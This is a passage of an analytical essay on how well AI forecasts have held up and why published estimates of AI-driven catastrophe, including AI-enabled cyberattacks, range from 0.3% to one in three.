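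In mid-2026, the median forecast of 17 people on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was still December 2035, although that question also requires a journal to publish the proof. Human mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years. That made a long wait seem reasonable, but it is a weak guide to how fast AI will solve them. The record of cyberattacks from before capable AI has the same weakness.

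Researchers' answers also depend on the wording of the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. But when the question was about automating every occupation, the date for an even chance was 2116. Jobs consist of tasks, so the two dates should be fairly close.

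### When the effects came late

Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. AI did become good at finding many kinds of abnormality, but American hospitals still offered a record number of radiology training posts in 2025, more than 1,200.

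Radiologists spend much of their day on work other than reading scans, such as advising doctors, talking to patients and supervising scans. Faster reading also encourages doctors to order more scans, and hospitals want a person to be responsible for the diagnosis. Hinton said in 2025 that he had meant only the reading of images, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. His record matters here because he also predicted an AI "Chernobyl" by the end of 2027. The radiology forecast suggests that he is better at judging what AI will be able to do than how soon it will change the world, though a single forecast is weak evidence.

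*Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), from an anonymous site, had judged five prominent predictions by September. Only the Olympiad gold medal prediction was correct. The failures were Hinton's remark, Amodei's claim that AI would soon write 90% of code, Elon Musk's claim that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's claim that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back further and includes the Nobel laureate Herbert Simon's 1965 claim that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Neither is a representative sample, because the archive deliberately leaves out successes and the ledger picks the most prominent claims.

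Todd judges company leaders' forecasts more favorably. He found that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. That would make their forecasts too early but still a useful guide to the next year or two. Todd has written for years that powerful AI may come soon, and he chose which forecasts to compare, so he may be too generous.

### Checking "AI 2027"

The scenario *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it gives many numbers and dates. They said 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to match people at most work, but their median estimate was later.

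| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
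| Rise in share prices, 2026 | 30% | Less than 30% |
| Protest against AI in Washington, 2026 | 10,000 people | None of that size |

The figures for 2025 come from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), in which the scenario's creators graded their own predictions. In February, they judged that progress on measurable predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used more data and raised the estimate to 70–90%. The scenario has AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027, 23 months after the scenario was published. At 80% of the scenario's pace, AI would reach that level after 29 months, around September 2027.

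Such a calculation is less precise than it looks. For example, the AI Futures Project measures the length of the coding tasks that AI can finish 80% of the time. That length was growing at 1.04 times the pace in the group's original model but only 0.66 times the pace on its published graph, because the graph contained an error. However, an outside check by Johannes Haus, a consultant who split the scenario into 66 testable claims, gave a similar result. He estimated that progress had been at about 70% of the predicted pace until recently, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Finds "AI 2027" Forecast Broadly on Track for Capabilities* (2026).

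The magazine's own check found the scenario largely right about revenue, electricity use, spending on data centres, and AI's skill at coding and hacking, but less accurate about share prices and protest. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which also expected human-level AI by about 2027, has a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of its eight main predictions on track and one clearly wrong, with the rest undecided. The clearly wrong prediction was that freely available models would fall behind. They have stayed within months of the best models, which makes attacks by criminals more likely than Aschenbrenner would have thought.

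All these checks cover the easier part of the forecast. The scenario's boldest claims, that AI will speed up its own development in 2027 and could then kill everyone, can't be tested yet. Three years of rising revenue is little evidence for them, because revenue could rise in much the same way whether or not they came true.

### Has capability outrun its effects?

The common summary of this record, that AI's abilities arrive sooner than expected and its effects on society later, is only partly right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* shows this using a survey of 421 forecasters.

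| End of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking challenges | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Most of these forecasters followed AI closely and expected fast progress. They were right about mathematics and overestimated coding, but they were badly wrong about hacking, the ability that matters most for attacks on infrastructure. They also underestimated revenue, an economic effect, by almost half, partly because the survey gave them an outdated starting figure. Ajeya Cotra, who came third, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her own answers were similarly too optimistic about test scores and far too pessimistic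 about revenue.

People also took up AI faster than expected. Todd reports that most forecasters on the expert panel thought AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. AI's larger effects, on employment, national output and politics, have lagged, but most forecasters correctly expected little change by now. The people who expected too much were mainly company leaders and others who thought AI would transform the economy within a few years.

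Self-reports can also overstate AI's effects. In a trial by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower, according to Newsroom America. The trial used AI tools from early 2025. A later study struggled to find programmers willing to work without AI, which may be evidence that they find it useful.

### Why the lag might last

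Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly but think that people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. In their example, AI may find promising drug molecules much faster, but patients still have to take them in trials that last for years. Better AI can't remove that delay by itself, though regulators could shorten it.

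They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that a computer can check, such as mathematical proofs, and its performance on open-ended ones. AI companies can train a model on checkable tasks millions of times with automatic feedback. When AI agents tried open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If most jobs are more like that research than like a proof, AI's success in mathematics is a poor guide to how much unemployment it might cause.

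The history of electricity supports the argument. Thomas Edison opened his first American power stations in 1882, but the economic historian Paul David showed that factories became much more productive only in the 1920s. Owners had first replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. The gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work.

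Kapoor and colleagues have just founded a research organisation based on this view, so they have a stake in it. A more serious problem is that the average lag of decades comes from technologies that people had to install and learn to use. Software spreads much faster than factories, and hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT within three years of its release.

### Why it might shorten suddenly

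A company that buys a tool has to reorganise its work around the tool. An AI agent that could do a whole job would be more like a new employee. It could read the company's instructions, use its existing programs and ask colleagues questions, so the company would have to change much less. New companies could also start with agents and take customers from companies that were slow to reorganise.

In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) use as a milestone the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. They argue that coding agents are already spreading rapidly. Annualised revenue from Anthropic's Claude Code rose from $500 million to over $2.5 billion in about half a year. But software is the most favourable case for rapid adoption, because programs can test code automatically and the customers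 are programmers.

Reliability could make the change abrupt elsewhere. Suppose a job has 20 steps a day and a mistake in any of them ruins the result.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of a day without mistakes |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

If an AI agent gets 95% of steps right, a company still needs someone to check everything, so few people lose their jobs. Between 95% and 99.9%, the agent becomes reliable enough to replace workers. Employment could therefore change little for years and then change quickly. Real agents can correct some of their mistakes, which would make that change come sooner, while laws and nervous customers would delay it.

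This lag protects workers better than it protects computer networks. Criminals don't need a regulator's approval or a customer's trust, and they can tolerate far more failures. An accountant who gets nine out of ten clients' taxes wrong will soon go out of business, but a criminal whose AI agent fails nine times out of ten can try 1,000 companies and break into about 100. The organisations that are slow to act are mostly the victims, such as the shops that left their fridges connected to the internet for three weeks after the French warning. Causing a long blackout would still take much more than breaking in.

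## What probabilities do forecasters give, and why do they differ so much?

In 2026, readers could find expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 of both 0.3% and more than 10%. Both figures come from careful surveys, but the surveys asked about very different events.

### The death of a tenth of humanity

The lower figure comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a group that the Forecasting Research Institute surveys regularly. The survey of May and June 2026 defined a catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of the world's population within five years, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that the median expert put the chance at 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

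A tenth of humanity is about 830 million people. Neither the Second World War, which killed roughly 3% of the world's population, nor a blackout that starved 100 million Americans would meet that threshold. A panel member could therefore think that AI might well cause a famine in one country and still put the chance of a death toll that large at 0.3%.

The answers depend heavily on how fast AI improves. If AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the chance of a catastrophe by then at 0.08%. If it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks, the estimate is 1%, about 12 times as high.

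The panel also considered a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it happens, experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it happens by 2031. For the experts, that implies a chance of roughly 15% by 2031. They most often expected the cause to be a cyberattack or errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure.

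So the same panel gives about 15% to one kind of AI disaster and 0.3% to another over almost the same period.

### Asking AI models instead

Since September, the institute has also put such questions to AI models every week. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) explains that each model searches the web, reads what it finds and submits a probability with a short rationale. The project launched with four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and the dashboard shows the median of their probabilities.

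On 10 September, the models' forecasts for an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030 and 6% by 2050. The 2050 figure is three times the experts' estimate, although individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models' agreement with the experts about 2030 is weaker confirmation than it looks, because a model that searches the web can find the panel's published answers.

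AIRO's cyber questions cover the total harm from cyber incidents at several levels of severity, each of which can be reached through deaths, illness or economic damage. One level is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion of damage, which values a death at $2.2 million. At that rate, the NotPetya attack's $10 billion of damage would count the same as about 4,500 deaths, though the attack is not known to have killed anyone. The models could therefore give the "100,000 deaths" level a high probability without predicting 100,000 deaths. The launch article explains these thresholds but doesn't give the cyber forecasts, which are on the dashboard and can change every week.

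AI models have become good forecasters of ordinary events. In July, one matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in late August, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer contest on Metaculus, a forecasting site. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but a year earlier he had written that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

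These contests mostly test forecasts about the next few weeks or months. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists harder kinds of question. When the institute tested models about a year earlier, they did much worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely something is if something else happens first. Specialists told Alexander that models had probably improved since but were still behind the best human forecasters. He adds that AI models, like human forecasters, tend to underestimate AI progress. In the summer of 2026, both gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year, shortly before AI solved one.

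AIRO's risk estimates depend on both of these weak points. The models' estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 rose by 42% when it was based on faster progress over the next six months than they had forecast.

### Why 18 of 24 risks came out above 10%

Researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland questioned 272 AI risk specialists from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the specialists saw everyone's answers and anonymous reasons and could change their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the specialists gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by September 2030 if governments and companies carry on as they are now. They gave dangerous AI capabilities the highest probability, 21.5%. They gave 21% to a category that combines cyberattacks with the development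 and use of weapons, including biological and nuclear ones. They lowered both estimates to 12% for a scenario with cost-effective precautions.

An outcome counted as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Outcomes that met neither threshold could also count, such as a global collapse of democracy. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

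The severity scale published by MIT FutureTech labels financial losses of $100 billion or more "Economic collapse to global economic collapse". But $100 billion is about 0.3% of American output and less than the damage from Hurricane Katrina, while a real economic collapse would cost the United States more than $3 trillion.

Ordinary crime might reach the MIT threshold. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects the yearly figure to reach $35 billion in 2028 and $46 billion in 2031 even if AI improves slowly. That would total about $170 billion over 2026–30. Much of it would not involve AI, but an expert could reach $100 billion by adding up five years of AI-assisted fraud, without assuming any single disaster.

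The method probably raised the numbers too. Participants divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and psychologists have found that people tend to spread their points too evenly in such tasks. An equal split would give "catastrophic" 20%. The experts didn't split their points equally, but this tendency could explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, even with precautions.

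The study also reports means, whereas the panel's figures are medians. If nine experts say 2% and one says 80%, the median is 2% and the mean is almost 10%. The participants rated only the risks they specialised in, and people tend to specialise in risks that worry them. The researchers acknowledge that their experts may be more concerned than most and are not trained forecasters, and they describe the percentages as a summary of belief rather than measured frequencies.

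MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for the public, gives the financial threshold alongside the deaths. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* also gives the financial threshold, but only after opening with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions".

### Bridgewater's one in three

The hedge fund Bridgewater gave the highest probability, and for the shortest period. Attar and Habib (2026) write in *Current Efforts Aren't Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* that the firm is managing money on the assumption of a one-in-three chance of "an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". They published this on 13 November, the day after a Microsoft outage whose cause they did not yet know.

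Attar and Habib argue that defenders have to fix every serious flaw because attackers need only one. Publishing a repair for open-source software also reveals the flaw to anyone who reads the code, and AI helps attackers exploit that flaw before everyone has installed the repair. The average time between the disclosure of a flaw and its first known use in an attack has fallen from a month to 11 days. Attacks that use flaws nobody has yet repaired have roughly doubled since the first freely available models with strong hacking skills came out. Programmers are also using AI to write millions of lines of code, which contain new flaws. Attar and Habib think that defenders' head start over the summer was a one-off, and that criminals have more left to learn from AI than defenders do.

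This is good evidence that attacks will become more frequent, but weak evidence about how much damage the worst one will do. If the chance of an economically destabilising attack used to be 2% a year, making such attacks twice as frequent would raise it to about 4%. For the chance to reach one in three, they would have to become 20 times as frequent. Attar and Habib expect exponential growth, which could eventually produce an increase that large, but the changes they measure so far are factors of two or three. They leave the likely economic effects to a later article and do not define "economically destabilizing" in their summary.

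A fund might also sensibly plan for a higher chance of an attack than its analysts believe, if it would lose far more by ignoring an attack than by preparing for one that never comes. The web version of Bridgewater's *Current Efforts Aren’t Enough to Slow the AI Cyber Virus* (2026) says that waiting for clear evidence would mean "being too late in markets". If the firm has already bought investments that gain when people fear an attack, it profits when other investors read its report and buy them too, whether or not an attack happens.

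### How much the definitions explain

| Source | Event | Deadline | Whose answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI directly causes the death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | Median expert | 0.3% |
| The same panel | AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | 2031 | Median expert | Roughly 15% |
| AIRO | AI directly causes the death of at least 10% of humanity | 2030 | Median of four AI models | 0.47% |
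| MIT study | Cyberattacks or weapons cause over a million deaths, over $100 billion of losses or a comparable harm | September 2030 | Mean of specialists | 21% |
| Bridgewater | An "economically destabilizing" attack | November 2027 | Two analysts at the firm | 33% |

At the lower threshold of $100 billion, the panel's estimate is close to the MIT study's. Most of the gap between 0.3% and 21% therefore comes from the different thresholds, not from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. The MIT study makes a similar point about earlier forecasting tournaments, which gave a 0.01–0.35% chance of an event that kills 800 million people by 2030.

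Bridgewater's estimate is harder to reconcile with the others. If the chance stayed at one in three each year, an attack of this kind would be 87% likely within five years, compared with the panel's 15% for a costly AI disaster of any kind. Perhaps Bridgewater has a smaller event in mind, since an attack could alarm investors without costing $100 billion. The panel also answered before the autumn's attacks and outages. Some members would probably give a higher figure now, but the panel's estimate would have to rise a lot to match Bridgewater's.

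The outcome a probability refers to can also change as people repeat the number. When the Forecasting Research Institute launched AIRO, it wrote that Dario Amodei had put the chance of human extinction at 25%. In the September 2025 interview it referred to, he gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean many things short of extinction.

### Why rare disasters barely test a forecaster

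We can check a forecaster's calibration by collecting all the events they gave a 10% chance and seeing whether about a tenth of them happened. This works well for elections and share prices, because a forecaster can answer hundreds of such questions in a few years.

Track records are a poor way to judge forecasts of catastrophes. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 20 unrelated disasters a 0.3% chance, and another gives each of them 3%. The chance that none of the disasters happens is 94% if the first forecaster is right and 54% if the second is, so seeing none would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate. It would take about 100 such questions without a disaster before the higher estimate looked clearly wrong. If each question takes five years to settle, nobody will have that record soon.

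Bridgewater's forecast would be easier to test if the firm defined the event. Suppose someone thinks the true chance is equally likely to be Bridgewater's one in three or 3%. After a year without an attack, they should think the 3% figure 59% likely to be right, up only slightly from 50%. After an attack, they should think Bridgewater's figure 92% likely to be right. A 2027 without an attack would therefore not refute Bridgewater's forecast, though many people would probably say it had.

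### Are such numbers worth having?

The economics writer Tim Harford thinks we should be wary of these probabilities. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), he responds to a claim by Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, that AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone within a decade. Geoffrey Hinton had called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knew how to make a sensible estimate.

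*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war. Tetlock made experts state exactly what would happen and by when, then waited to see whether they were right. That method does not work for human extinction, because if it happened, nobody would be alive to score the forecast.

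Harford also thinks that many forecasts serve another purpose, such as getting attention or building a reputation. A forecast can also be accurate but useless. He tells the story of planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. They gave little thought to whether people would get it from mainframes or laptops, which mattered far more to their company.

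His objection is strongest against a bare probability of extinction. Many people would survive most of the disasters in the 2026 warnings and could check the forecast. Companies and governments also have to act as if they had some probability in mind, even if they never write one down. Suppose a long blackout would cost $1 trillion, and spare transformers and other precautions costing $2 billion a year would halve the risk. The precautions are worth buying if the chance of such a blackout is above 0.4% a year. A planner would buy them whether the true figure was 1% or 5%, and so doesn't need to know which it is.

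Harford thinks one advantage of AIRO is that it also covers smaller losses that we can observe and learn from. Suppose that attacks costing ten times as much are always five times rarer. A 20% chance each year of a $10 billion attack would then imply a 4% chance of a $100 billion attack and a 0.8% chance of a $1 trillion attack. But the pattern may not hold for the largest attacks. Backups and repair crews might limit the damage, or a very large attack might overwhelm them. To find out which, somebody has to think through how the attack would work, as Harford wanted the computer company to do.

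### How often economies collapse

When forecasters have no track record of predicting a kind of event, they can start from its base rate, which is how often it has happened in the past. No cyberattack has yet caused a catastrophe, so past attacks are little help in estimating one, but economists have collected long records of economic collapse.

*Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (Barro and Ursúa, 2008) found 95 collapses in consumption per person across 24 countries and 152 in output per person across 36. These figures imply that a typical country has about a 3.5% chance of a collapse each year, or one roughly every 29 years. The average fall was 21–22% and took three and a half years. The paper's NBER version gives the example of wartime France, where output per person fell by 41%.

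War caused many of these collapses. Barro and Ursúa found that leaving out wars removes most of the largest falls. According to a summary of later research on 25 countries, quoted in The American Prospect, 45% of collapses that coincided with a stock-market crash were associated with war. If the same share applies to all collapses, the rate without war is about 1.9% a year, or 9% over five years. This is a rough estimate, because collapses that come with a crash may not be typical.

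Even 1.9% is probably too high for a rich country today. Rich countries have had only a handful of such falls in peacetime since 1950, and Greece's after 2008 was one of the worst. The 152 collapses in the data also cluster around the world wars and the 1930s, so they are less informative than 152 independent collapses would be. Still, a forecast of a 5% chance of economic collapse within five years may be little higher than one based on history alone, without AI.

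The later research is also relevant to a crash in AI shares. After share prices fell by at least 25%, allowing for inflation and dividends, the chance of a 10% fall in output or consumption was 30%, or 20% outside wartime. Output or consumption fell by 25% or more after only 3% of crashes outside wartime. The Nasdaq had not fallen by a quarter by early December 2026. If it does, a 20% chance of a 10% fall in output or consumption would be too pessimistic for the United States, because many of those crashes happened before governments insured bank deposits, and share prices often fall because an economy is already collapsing. Even so, the risk is high enough that a moderate recession can't be assumed to be the worst possible result.

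### From an attack to hunger

No forecaster has published a probability that an AI-enabled attack will cause mass hunger. We can get a sense of it by starting with Bridgewater's one in three and adding the steps that would have to follow. The attack would have to cut power across a region, the power would have to stay off for more than a month, and relief would have to fail. The table shows the chance of getting as far as each step if every step after the attack has a 5% or a 20% chance. The 5% and 20% are illustrations, not estimates.

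| Step reached | 5% at each step | 20% at each step |
|---|---|---|
| An economically destabilising attack within a year | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| Power fails across a region | 1 in 60 | 1 in 15 |
| The outage lasts more than a month | 1 in 1,200 | 1 in 75 |
| Relief fails | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 375 |

If two people's estimates differ by a factor of four at each of three steps, their final forecasts differ by a factor of 64. This is another reason forecasts of disaster vary so much, even among people who agree about the event.

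Past attacks give some reason to prefer the lower values. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* describes a July 2026 report by Matthew van der Merwe on catastrophic attacks on the American grid. He thinks that to be catastrophic, an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, which is about ten thousand times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. The attack in the calculation might also hit banks instead of the grid, so the chance of a regional power loss could be well under 5%.

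However, each probability has to assume that the earlier steps have already happened. For example, the table should use the chance that a power cut lasts a month after someone has deliberately blacked out a whole region, not the tiny chance that an ordinary power cut lasts that long. A very capable attacker would make several steps more likely at once.

Suppose one in ten of these attackers is very capable and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each step, while the others have a 5% chance. The average chance of success at the first step is 9.5%. But if a region loses power, the attacker is probably one of the capable ones, because the others usually fail, so the next step has a much higher chance of success.

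| | Using the average each time | Allowing for what has already happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regional power loss | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Outage of more than a month | 9.5% | 29% |
| Failed relief | 9.5% | 46% |
| Whole chain, starting from one in three | 1 in 3,500 | 1 in 240 |

In this example, multiplying the averages makes the disaster look about 15 times less likely than it is. Almost all the danger comes from the few capable attackers, so a forecaster should spend more time estimating how many there are than assessing what a typical criminal can do.

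The 46% chance that relief fails is probably too high, though. Skill at breaking into computers helps an attacker keep the power off, but relief depends mostly on governments, lorry drivers and neighbouring countries. If relief fails only 5% of the time, whoever the attacker is, the chance of the whole chain happening falls to about 1 in 2,200.
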